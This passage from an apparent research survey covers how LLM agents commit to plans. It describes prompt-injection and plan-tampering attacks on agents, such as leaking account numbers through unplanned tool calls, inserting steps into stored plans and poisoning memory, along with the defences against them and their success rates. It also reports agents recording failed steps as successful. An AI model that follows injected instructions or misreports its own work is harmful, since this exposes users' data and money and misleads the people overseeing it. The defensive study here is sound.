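A stricter definition, requiring that the attacker learn nothing about the user's data, would rule out an assistant whose job is to send the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. Under Dongol's definition, the assistant may disclose the calendar, because the reference agent also does so when it gets a genuine request, but it may not disclose a password reset code, which the reference agent would never disclose.

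A fixed plan alone doesn't meet this standard. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan is to look up an account number, read an email and summarise it for the user. No step sends anything to anyone else. But the model that writes the summary also has a tool for fetching web pages, and an injection can make it use that tool to pass on the account number. The agent still completes every planned step, but it takes an unplanned one between them.

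The main theorem gives a sufficient remedy. Suppose the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted material, and never gives those tools back. Then every plan is relatively secure, under these conditions:

- Each injection produces a single tool call.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.
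- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any blocked calls. A difference in the number of messages does not by itself count as a leak.
- The run comes to an end. A second version of the theorem covers endless runs, provided that the model cannot go on obeying injections forever.

The agent needs to give up its ability to send messages before it reads an untrusted email. If it waits until afterward, an injection in the email can make it send a message in the meantime.

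Dongol also analyses simplified versions of CaMeL's design. Without records of where values came from, the second model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan then sends. Adding those records and a monitor that blocks private values from being sent makes the agent secure however the second model behaves, but it also prevents the agent from sending the honest reply.

The records can also miss a leak through the plan's branches. Suppose the plan sends "1" or "0" depending on the second model's answer. Neither message is private, so both pass the check, but an injection can make the choice between them reveal something about the notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to close this gap, which Dongol leaves for future work.

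The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to an injection that makes the agent delete a file without revealing anything. It also excludes malicious tool descriptions, and it assumes a trusted planner but doesn't require the plan to be correct. If the plan sends the account number to the wrong person, the reference agent does too, so the real agent still counts as secure.

### Values chosen by an attacker

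*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) adds protection for the values a frozen plan uses, the tool descriptions the planner reads, and the results the agent remembers. Its planner writes in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, consult the second model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. The language is so limited that software can trace, before the plan runs, where every value will go. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that such analysis is difficult for CaMeL's plans because they use Python.

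SPA gives each value one label for confidentiality (C) and one for integrity (I), which is how far the system trusts it. A value that combines several sources takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them. It may pass from a source to a destination only if

C(source) ≤ C(destination) and I(source) ≥ I(destination)

The first condition keeps private data away from tools not cleared to receive it, and the second keeps untrusted data out of sensitive actions. For example, an account number from an emailed invoice has low integrity, so a payment tool that requires high integrity will reject it. The number's integrity stays low even if the second model summarises the invoice.

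Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and 949 attacks per setting.

| Setting | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen plan | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Frozen plan and label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Frozen plan, tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| All three | 6.7% | 0.0% |

With a frozen plan alone, only four attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task. Ma and colleagues list this task as a request to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions in it, so the user had in effect asked the agent to obey text that an attacker could edit.

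The label checks stopped these four attacks, but they also rejected the plan in about 53% of runs, usually because it passed a tool's output to a more sensitive tool. Many legitimate tasks require this, such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file. In the runs with an attack, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 54.7% to 29.5%, a loss of about 240 tasks, or about 60 for each attack prevented. If only one task in a hundred came under attack, several thousand tasks would be lost for each attack prevented.

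This could still be worthwhile for large bank transfers, and the checks would prevent more harm against a stronger attack than the standard one used in these tests. The main results also don't include the same model without a frozen plan, so they don't show how many attacks the freezing itself stopped.

### Tool descriptions and remembered material

The planner needs a list of the available tools, so its input normally includes their names and descriptions. A malicious description can therefore influence the plan before the agent freezes it.

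SPA has an optional mode that hides the tool descriptions. A model works out from the user's request alone what tools the task would need, the planner writes a plan for these imagined tools, and software tries to match them to real ones. The matching failed in about three quarters of runs, which explains the low completion rates in the table. The absence of successful attacks is also weaker evidence that this mode is secure, because only 9–12% of plans ran.

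COBRA takes a lighter-weight approach. The user approves each tool description, and COBRA stores a digital fingerprint of it. If the description later changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the agent stops. In five tests of altered descriptions, four attacks succeeded without this check and none with it. But the fingerprint only shows that the description is the one the user approved, so a description that was malicious from the start would still pass if the user failed to notice.

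A similar problem arises when an agent keeps results from one request for use in the next. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user has an agent retrieve an invoice on Monday and asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. Hidden instructions in the invoice could influence Tuesday's plan. Even without them, if the invoice contains an attacker's account number, a correct plan could still send the money to the attacker.

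SPA therefore hides stored results from the planner. On Tuesday, the planner sees only a short note it wrote on Monday about what the result would be. The software retrieves the actual invoice during execution, with its original labels attached. When an earlier result was available, the agent still retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

In a version of AgentDojo with several requests per task, showing the stored results to the planner raised the task completion rate from 62.5% to 65.9% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. The increase in attacks is small, but Girrens and Wang caution that they only weakly tested attacks through stored results, because their injections came from standard AgentDojo tasks and were not designed to stay inactive until a later request.

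### When the plan itself is compromised

The defences above depend on an intact plan. Zingrillo and colleagues, for instance, assume that an attacker cannot modify the plan once COBRA has committed to it. To test what happens when an attacker can, Patlan and colleagues inserted steps into the stored plan of Agent-E, a web agent in which one model plans and another operates the browser. Agent-E's planner reviews progress after every step and can adjust the plan.

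The first test covered four possible attacker goals, with 15 examples of each and five runs per example. Some insertions were unrelated to the user's task, while others matched its subject.

| Attacker's aim | Success with an unrelated insertion | Success with an insertion that fitted the task |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's answer to a question of opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% |
| Promote a product | not stated | 78.7% |
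| Leak private data | 0% | 35.6% |
| Make the agent give a false answer to a factual question | 0% | 18.7% |

Insertions that connected the user's task more closely with the attacker's aim leaked private data in 53.3% of runs.

The gap between opinions and facts suggests that the agent was better at rejecting a bad step when it could check that step against something. A web page can disprove a factual claim but can't settle which product has been the most influential, so the agent has little basis for rejecting a plausible opinion in its plan.

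The second test used 45 tasks from a benchmark of real websites, and the attacker always aimed to leak private data. Patlan and colleagues added explicit safety rules to the agents' prompts, along with markers meant to make the agent treat web content as data. These defences sharply reduced the success of ordinary prompt injection, but tampering with Agent-E's plan still succeeded in 46% of cases. The markers apply to text from web pages, but the inserted step appeared to be part of the agent's own plan.

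The agent Browser-use has no separate planner, so the researchers altered its stored memory instead, and the attack succeeded in 63% of cases. Both figures are for the most closely connected insertions. Insertions that merely fitted the task succeeded in 20.6% of cases against Agent-E and 31% against Browser-use.

These agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) tested five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 50 tasks. Each attack inserted a harmful step into the agent's plan and put it back whenever the agent replanned. The attacks succeeded in 26–58% of runs, depending on the model. Attacks through tool output succeeded only 1.8% of the time on the same set of tasks.

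The models in this experiment also reviewed their own plans and could flag them as unsafe, but by default the software recorded the warning and continued the run. When Wang made warnings stop the run, the attack success rate fell to 0–2%, and the change stopped at most 2% of harmless tasks. On a larger set of 200 tasks, attacks still succeeded in 5.3% of runs overall and in 31.7% of runs with one model, whose warnings the software often could not interpret.

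The models had often noticed the problem, and the harm came from software that continued with the plan anyway. This is close to amplification, since the same model with the same corrupt plan did much worse when its objection had no effect. But stopping the run only prevents the attack, while a successful departure from the plan would also complete the user's task.

Even when the software ignored the warnings, the attack failed in 42–74% of runs. Wang's formula gives a minimum success rate of 1 − p_d × p_e, where p_d is the chance that the model flags the attack and p_e is the chance that the software then stops. If the software never stops, p_e is 0 and the formula predicts that every attack succeeds. Something else must have prevented many of them, perhaps a later refusal by the model or a revision of the plan. An executor that carried out the stored plan exactly could let some of these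 attacks succeed.

The results for Agent-E suggest the same thing. Its planner rejected unrelated insertions because it compared them with the user's request. An executor bound to its stored plan would lack that check, so even a crude insertion might succeed. The study doesn't show how large this effect would be, because it never varied plan enforcement. Comparing Agent-E with Browser-use can't isolate the effect either, because they differ in their whole design and in what the attacker changed.

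Checking where values came from might not catch a corrupt plan. CaMeLoT treats a value written directly into the plan as trusted, and SPA gives such a value the same label as the user's request. That makes sense when the planner has seen only trusted material. But if an attacker has changed the plan, an account number the attacker put there could get the same label as something the user typed.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the plan where only trusted software can edit it, or by storing a fingerprint of the plan, as COBRA does for tool descriptions. These measures would protect the plan from later tampering, but they wouldn't help if a malicious tool description or an old invoice had already influenced the planner, because the agent would then be protecting the attacker's version. Detecting this requires comparing the plan with the user's request before the agent carries it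 out.

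## When should an agent drop its plan?

An agent should reconsider its plan when it has evidence that the plan will fail, and when the likely benefit of reconsidering outweighs the effort. How often this happens depends on how fast the world changes, how much effort planning takes, and whether mistakes can be undone. If the agent reads untrusted material, an attacker can fake the evidence that the plan will fail.

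### Why plans should resist change

Philosophers and AI researchers worked on this question long before language models. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) argues that plans save deliberation. An agent that has decided to fly to Lisbon on Friday doesn't need to compare Friday with Thursday every time it opens a web page, and can move on to choosing a fare. This works only if the plan is stable, meaning that the agent doesn't readily reconsider it. But people make plans with incomplete information, so a plan should still be open to reconsideration.

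Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent:

1. The agent generates options, either to fill in its plan or to respond to something new.
2. A compatibility filter discards the options that conflict with the plan.
3. A "filter override" rescues a discarded option if it meets conditions set in advance, such as a large saving.
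4. The agent deliberates about the options that remain, and may change its plan as a result.

Some of the systems described earlier use a checker that discards every action that doesn't match the plan, which makes it a compatibility filter without an override.

The override has to work without information about how the deliberation would turn out, so it can make two kinds of mistake. This table shows what can happen when the booking agent comes across something that conflicts with its plan to buy the Flex fare.

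| | Deliberation would change the plan | Deliberation would not change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override triggers | The agent reads the refund notice, compares fares and switches. | The agent sees a sale banner, compares all the fares again and still chooses Flex. |
| Override does not trigger | The agent ignores the refund notice and buys the wrong ticket. | The agent ignores the banner and saves time. |

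An override that is too sensitive wastes effort (top right), and one that is not sensitive enough misses real problems (bottom left). Bratman and colleagues add that even a justified change takes time, so a small improvement may not be worth the deliberation.

They also recommend leaving plans partly open. Someone can plan to buy a book without deciding which credit card to use. If the conditions for the Flex fare change, an agent that planned to "buy a refundable fare" can keep its plan, but one that planned to "buy the Flex fare" has to drop it. An agent that waits to decide how to carry out its plan will need to drop it less often, although a vaguer plan also leaves fewer details to check when enforcing it.

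### What should give way?

When an agent's next action conflicts with its plan, it can restore consistency by changing either one. The philosopher John Broome defends a "wide-scope" view of rational requirements that allows both. On this view, rationality requires that if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary, you intend the means. You can meet this requirement by adopting the means or by giving up the end. On a "narrow-scope" view, intending the end would be enough to require the means, however foolish the end.

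Most enforcement is narrow in this sense, because it keeps the plan fixed and changes the action, while replanning changes the plan. The wide-scope view allows both but doesn't determine which is better in a given case.

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) gives conditions for dropping a goal. In the strictest form of commitment, which they call fanatical, an agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. In a relativised form, the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing that some other condition holds, such as its reason for adopting the goal.

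The booking agent can still buy a Flex ticket after the airline changes the conditions, so it would do so if it were fanatically committed to that step. If its commitment depended on Flex being refundable, the refund notice would end that commitment. The agent would still have the goal of getting a refundable ticket and would look for another way to achieve it. A plan that only lists steps leaves out the reasons for them, which makes it harder for the agent, or for software that enforces the plan, to recognise when a step no longer serves its purpose.

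### Is it irrational to stick to a plan?

An agent has no obvious reason to give weight to an earlier decision. If the planned action is still best, the agent has reason to take it even without the plan. If it isn't, sticking to it looks like rule worship, which means following a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

Bratman replies that people usually don't decide afresh whether to reconsider. They rely on habits, and he says we should judge a habit by its results over many cases. A good habit will sometimes keep a person on a worse plan, but constantly reconsidering would lead to worse results overall.

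This defends an agent that didn't reconsider its plan. It is a much weaker defense of an agent that has read the refund notice and worked out that the plan will fail, because that agent has already done the deliberation. Enforcement can hold an agent to its plan even then, so it needs a different justification, such as that the agent's judgement is unreliable or open to manipulation.

Bratman's reply also depends on deliberation taking time and effort. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, points out that if deliberation took neither, an agent could compare all its options all the time. He thinks many ordinary plans, such as when to change the subject of a conversation, are too open-ended for this. The test for whether to reconsider must therefore take less time and effort than deliberation, so it can't predict the outcome perfectly.

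Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its plan when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with very little effort. For example, if a favourite musician announces a local concert, someone who has planned a trip to New York might reconsider the trip without first working out what cancelling would cost. This rule is better at catching new opportunities than failing plans. The refund notice doesn't make any other fare more attractive, so the booking agent also needs a quick way to test whether its own plan still works.

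He also distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it, because an agent can reconsider its plan and then keep it. This distinction is useful when an attacker may have supplied the reason to reconsider.

### Bold and cautious agents

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world for testing such strategies. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by filling holes with tiles while the world changes unpredictably.

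Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld without tiles, in which the agent scored by reaching holes before they disappeared. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, and a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the maximum possible score, and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

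Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a closer one had appeared. When planning took longer, the advantage shifted towards bold agents. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered when particular events occurred, such as the target hole disappearing, and these agents could combine the advantages of boldness and caution.

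A simple model shows why the best rate of reconsideration depends on these factors. Suppose an agent checks its plan every k steps, and each check costs c. At each step, there is a small probability h that the plan goes wrong, after which every further step wastes w until the next check. On average, about k/2 steps pass before that check, so:

average cost per step = c/k + hwk/2

This is lowest when k = √(2c/(hw)). If c and w are both 1 and h is 0.02, the agent should check every 10 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should check every 5 steps. If each check instead uses four times as many resources, it should check every 20 steps.

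In the model, every wasted step is equally harmful. A booking agent can undo most of its steps, but perhaps not the payment, so it should check its plan just before paying, even if it checked one step earlier.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage fuel and could stockpile tiles. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times. The most committed agent did better than the least committed at every rate of change. The advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank. It was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest speed.

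Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. In a slow world, the agent has time to consider the few new options that arise. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to deliberate, so commitment helps more. But in a very fast world, the agent completes only a few of the available tasks, and it loses a lot by ignoring a good one.

Caution never did better than commitment in Pollack's experiments, unlike in Kinny and Georgeff's. This may be because Pollack's committed agent still had a filter override, which let it respond to important changes. If so, strong commitment with well-chosen exceptions may work better than either extreme.

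### Planning on assumptions

An agent with incomplete information also has to decide how far ahead to plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches. A conservative agent plans only as far as it has seen and extends the plan as it learns more. An aggressive agent fills the gaps with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal, and replans when the environment rejects an action.

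In the main test, agents had to reach a coin in a nine-room building. They knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. Some of the aggressive agents received ten statistics about the buildings, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. Huang and colleagues also tested two mixed strategies. In one, the agent starts aggressively and turns conservative after a certain number of failures. In the other, the model chooses how to plan.

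The next table shows averages per task for three models (DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B), which wrote the plans directly.

| Strategy | Tasks solved | Failed attempts | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mixed, switches after failures, with statistics | 100% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
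| Mixed, model chooses, with statistics | 100% | 1.4 | 2.5 |

All the strategies solved nearly every task. With the statistics, aggressive planning needed about 40% fewer calls than conservative planning but had about 1.5 more failed attempts per task. Switching from aggressive to conservative planning after failures used slightly more calls than staying aggressive, but prevented about a third of the failed attempts.

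On these averages, aggressive planning with the statistics saves about 1.8 calls but adds 1.5 failures, so it is worthwhile if a failed action does less harm than about 1.2 extra calls. Without the statistics, it saves only 0.6 calls and adds 2.8 failures, so a failed action would have to do less harm than about 0.2 extra calls. In this game, a failed action means trying to walk through a wall, which leaves the agent where it was. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures have serious consequences, as in a laboratory.

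The results were similar in a simulated household, where the agents could rely on common sense about where things are kept. Aggressive planning reduced calls by 33% for DeepSeek-Flash and 38% for Qwen3.8-27B, again with more failures. But Gemini-3-Flash, tested on only ten tasks, used slightly more calls when it planned aggressively.

Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test problems themselves, so the agents that received them always had accurate information. The conservative agents received no statistics, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the information from the value of committing to a full plan.

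Misleading statistics could cause more failures, because the models treated likely connections almost as facts. This happened when the models described the building in a formal language and a conventional planning program worked out the route. Giving Gemini-3-Flash the statistics raised the number of failures per task from 0.47 to 0.79, counting only failures in which its description contradicted something it had been told or had already seen. It sometimes put back a connection it had already found to be missing. An agent that does this can replan after every failure and still repeat the same mistake.

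Rejected actions are also a late warning. In 20% of the aggressive agents' planning rounds, a move took the agent to a different room from the one in its plan, and the agent continued because the move had worked. In nearly all of these rounds, the environment rejected a later move. A booking agent that chooses the wrong ticket may get no such warning, because the airline will still accept payment.

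### Replanning when something unexpected happens

An agent can catch some problems earlier by predicting the result of each action. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes up to five actions at a time and briefly describes what it expects each to achieve. After each action, a separate check compares the description with what the agent observes. If they match, the agent carries out the next action without another call to the planning model. If they don't, it discards the remaining actions and replans from what it now sees.

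In one example, a simulated robot plans to pick up a pear and then go to the sofa, but there is no pear. An agent without the check goes to the sofa empty-handed, while the agent with the check notices the problem and replans.

This table compares three ways of acting, scored out of 100. Cost is the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) weighted by price, relative to an agent that plans one action at a time.

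| Test | One action at a time | Several actions, no check | Several actions, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text | 88.8 (cost 1.00) | 83.6 (0.57) | 88.6 (0.65) |
| Science tasks in text | 89.4 (1.00) | 82.6 (0.41) | 88.9 (0.69) |
| Household tasks with images | 66.9 (1.00) | 56.6 (0.38) | 67.8 (0.71) |

The check recovered almost all of the performance lost by planning several actions at once, and cost 29–35% less than planning one at a time. It also did better than a method that replanned only when the environment reported a failure, by 3.7 points on household tasks and 5.2 on science tasks. Each of these two comparisons used one model.

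The check was highly accurate on text but made more mistakes with images. Outcomes matched expectations in about 29% of the cases checked in the image tests, compared with 67% in the text tests. The agent therefore replanned often in the image tests, and a good part of its saving came from actions that needed no check.

Zhu and colleagues note that a match between the expected and actual results doesn't show that the overall strategy is right. If the booking agent expects a confirmation page after paying for Flex, the page will appear and the check will pass, even if Flex was the wrong choice. The check also can't detect a mismatch until after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action can't be undone.

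Another rule in their system might protect the booking agent better. When the agent looks something up, it makes no prediction. It then discards any later actions in the batch that would change something, because it planned them without the new information. An agent that opened the fare conditions would therefore have to decide again before paying, though it would still have to recognise that the conditions ruled out its plan.

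### Replanning on real websites

Replanning also helps when the original plan is incomplete or doesn't fit the website. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents 104 tasks on live websites. Each agent wrote a list of subgoals and tried to complete them one by one, and a language model judged whether it had completed each one. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could replan once, either by continuing from its last success or by starting over.

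One round of replanning substantially raised the share of subgoals completed and the share of tasks solved, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. But the new plans were less similar to human-written plans than the old ones were. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps that exactly matched a step in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. For plans in a more formal language, it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

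Aghzal and colleagues suggest that exploring the site led to plans that were easier to carry out. If the agent decided to continue its old plan, it was told to list only the steps that remained, so some of the missing steps may simply have been completed already.

The experiment does not compare replanning with a second attempt at the original plan, so part of the gain may come from having more chances. The model's judgements about whether a subgoal had succeeded, which triggered replanning, were also imperfect. Aghzal and colleagues agreed with 41 of the 50 judgements in a sample. A wrong judgement can make an agent abandon a step that worked or build on one that failed.

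Better plans also have limited effect when the agent can't carry them out. Even with human-written plans, the most successful agent completed only 36.4% of tasks. When an agent keeps clicking the wrong button, replanning may needlessly replace a correct plan. In the comparison of executors described earlier, Oota and colleagues likewise found that revising a plan helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

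### Errors that outlast the plan

An agent may already have taken actions that dropping its plan won't undo. If it has paid for a Flex ticket, for example, the new plan has to include cancelling the ticket or asking for an exception. The agent can do this only if its record of past actions is accurate.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 situations in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. They edited the agent's history but left the wrong value in the grid, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next few unfinished entries ended up correct.

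- With the original history, 50% were correct.
- With an added note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, 66% were correct. A note of the same length with no useful content gave 51%.
- With a history rewritten to show that the agent had already entered the correct value, 44% were correct.

Both the helpful note and the rewritten history contained the right answer. The rewritten history probably did harm partly because it marked the entry as finished. But most of the loss came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain that part. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. So telling an agent that its plan has gone wrong may not be enough.

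In a second experiment, an agent had just tried to make a change through an app, such as sending an email. Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether the change really happened and whether the agent's record showed success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that the same two models then completed.

| | The change happened | The change did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Record shows success | 49% | 28% |
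| Record shows failure | 38% | 45% |

An accurate record was better in both cases. When the record wrongly showed failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the change, much as a booking agent might buy a second ticket. In tasks where the change added a database entry, the model added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the record correctly showed success.

The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have made the models more willing to repeat the step. Pakhomov and colleagues also created these mismatches deliberately, so the results don't measure how often they occur in practice. But false records also arose on their own in the runs they took the grid situations from. Agents in those runs declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of these contained a wrong value that was recorded as successfully entered.

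If software that keeps an agent on its plan marks a step as done just because the agent attempted it, the agent may never return to that step. An agent that replans should keep a record of its mistakes and check the current state of the world before it builds on earlier steps.

### When an attacker supplies the reason to replan

An agent that revises its plan after reading untrusted text gives whoever wrote it a way to change the plan. Suppose the booking agent reads that Flex tickets are no longer refundable and that a different agency still sells refundable ones. If the airline wrote this, the agent should look for another ticket. If an attacker posted it in a customer review, buying from that agency could send the user's money to the attacker.

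Freezing the plan stops such text from adding steps, but it also prevents legitimate revisions. The replanning methods above allow those revisions, but may also let such text change the plan. In Zhu and colleagues' system, for instance, an attacker who controlled a page could cause a mismatch and also write the text the agent then used to replan. None of these replanning experiments tested attacks.

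Developers can choose arrangements between these extremes.

| What the agent does when it reads something unexpected | If Flex really is no longer refundable | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its frozen plan | It buys the wrong ticket. | Supply values for the planned steps |
| Takes a branch approved in advance | It switches fares, if the planner foresaw the problem. | Push the agent into the wrong branch |
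| Stops, and a planner that has not read the text writes a new plan | It may find another fare. | Cause false alarms and rule out good options |
| Asks the user to approve any new step | It switches fares if the user agrees. | Lead the agent to propose a harmful step that looks reasonable |
| Revises its plan freely | It switches fares. | Redirect the agent |

Approved branches work well for predictable problems. The original plan could include an instruction to check the conditions before paying and to try the next refundable fare if the check fails. But the planner has to foresee the problem, and each branch needs limits like those in COBRA, described earlier, to stop attackers from exploiting it.

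Cariani's distinction between reconsidering and revising suggests the arrangement in the third row. Untrusted text could make the agent reconsider its plan without helping to write the new one. The part of the system that reads the page would send the planner one message from a short fixed list, such as "the chosen fare failed the refund check". The planner would then write a new plan from that message and the user's original request.

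This would keep the attacker's agency out of the new plan, but the attacker could still influence it. An attacker could use repeated false alarms to rule out good fares until only a bad one was left. It would help if the agent stopped and asked the user after a set number of revisions. The planner would also miss useful details from the page, so it might choose another fare with the same problem.

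Asking the user for approval allows revisions that nobody foresaw. To reduce the number of requests, software could approve changes within limits the user has set, such as any refundable fare from the same airline under €300. It would need to check the price and refund conditions with a trusted source, since the attacker might have written those too. Changes outside the limits, such as buying from a new agency, would go to the user. Protection would then depend on whether the user notices what is wrong with the proposal.

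Developers can also set different rules for different actions. Searching for and comparing fares is easy to undo, so the agent could revise that part of its plan freely, provided its searches couldn't reveal private data. Before paying, it would need either the user's approval or confirmation from a trusted source that the fare met the user's limits. A fake notice could then waste the agent's time but not authorise a payment.

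## Does a binding plan make oversight easier, even when the plan is wrong?

A binding plan makes oversight easier because a reviewer can see what the agent is going to do and stop it in time. But the reviewer has to recognise that the plan is wrong, and in the largest experiment described below, people trusted imperfect plans as often as correct ones. Rewarding an agent for matching its plan could also lead it to write plans that give a reviewer less to check.

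### The case for a predictable agent

The strongest argument for enforcement is that it lets users check what the agent will do before it acts, which holds whether or not enforcement raises the success rate. Suppose the booking agent shows its user a plan to buy a Flex ticket, and the user knows that Flex tickets are non-refundable. If the plan is binding, the agent will do what it wrote and nothing else, so the user can reject the plan before any money is spent. The user's approval means much less if the plan is only advisory, because the agent may do something the user never saw.

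On this argument, even helpful departures from the plan make oversight harder. Suppose the user approves a refundable morning flight, but it sells out and the agent buys a refundable evening flight instead. That may suit the user, or it may make them miss a dinner in Lisbon. If the agent changes one booking in ten this way, the user has to check all ten to find the one that changed.

Some developers already rely on plans to make oversight easier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at one technology company. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and checked it to save themselves the work of reviewing the code. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

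This shortcut is safe only if agents follow their plans. Oota and colleagues found that agents given a plan as text often did not, so enforcing plans would make the shortcut safer. But it would not help developers notice that a plan was wrong.

### Do people notice a wrong plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws.

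The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, one could correct the agent's actions during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

The next table shows how often the 127 people who could not edit the plan said they trusted it. The last column gives the success rate in the group that could not change anything.

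| Task | Quality of the plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2 | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 94% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Book return flights | 5 | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average across the tasks, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their approval was almost no help in telling whether a plan was sound. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

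The result is less damning for some tasks than for others. He et al. count it as a mistake to trust any plan rated below 5, but the credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is the clearest failure. Its plan put both exchanges into a single step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, as a tutorial had explained, so it always missed one exchange.

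The participants were also handling imaginary money, and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People might read more carefully when an agent is about to spend their own savings. Newer models probably write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the errors that remain could be harder to spot.

### What happened when people could step in

Letting people edit the plan did not reliably improve it. On the currency task, editing raised success from 0% to about 12%, because a few participants noticed the problem and split the step in two. On the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, editing lowered success from about 92% to 79%. Participants who edited plans also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

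In the currency task, people who controlled the execution could replace an action with a different one but could not add a step, so once the plan was approved they could not fix the missing exchange even if they noticed it. Nobody who couldn't edit the plan completed the task. The experiment doesn't measure amplification, because it had no agent that was free to add the exchange itself, but it shows that a fixed plan can block a human's correction as well as an agent's.

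For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose from about 5% to 22% when people could check each action. Across the study, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a usable action. Approving a plan gives people little control over an agent that carries it out this badly, which is an argument for enforcing the plan.

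The experiment supports the claim that reviewers need agents to follow their plans. But it undermines the other half of the oversight argument, because the reviewers in the experiment seldom noticed when an agent should not have followed its plan.

### Approval in everyday coding

Professional developers don't always look closely at what a coding agent does, although they should be better at judging a coding plan than members of the public are at judging a plan for currency exchange. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help,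 since 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who were not. This may be because they used agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

These answers concern single actions. Developers may read plans more carefully, because a plan is one document that comes before the work starts, while requests to approve actions interrupt it repeatedly. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a collection of developers' own accounts, one developer insists on reviewing the plan before the agent "does a ton of work". In the survey, developers who inspected a file-by-file comparison of the changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review. They may be more careful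 people, but the comparison also gives them something definite to check, which may make review easier.

Some developers want the agent to ask before it departs from the plan. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested, 59% wanted this, compared with 34% of the others. But if the agent asks too often, users will probably start approving its requests out of habit.

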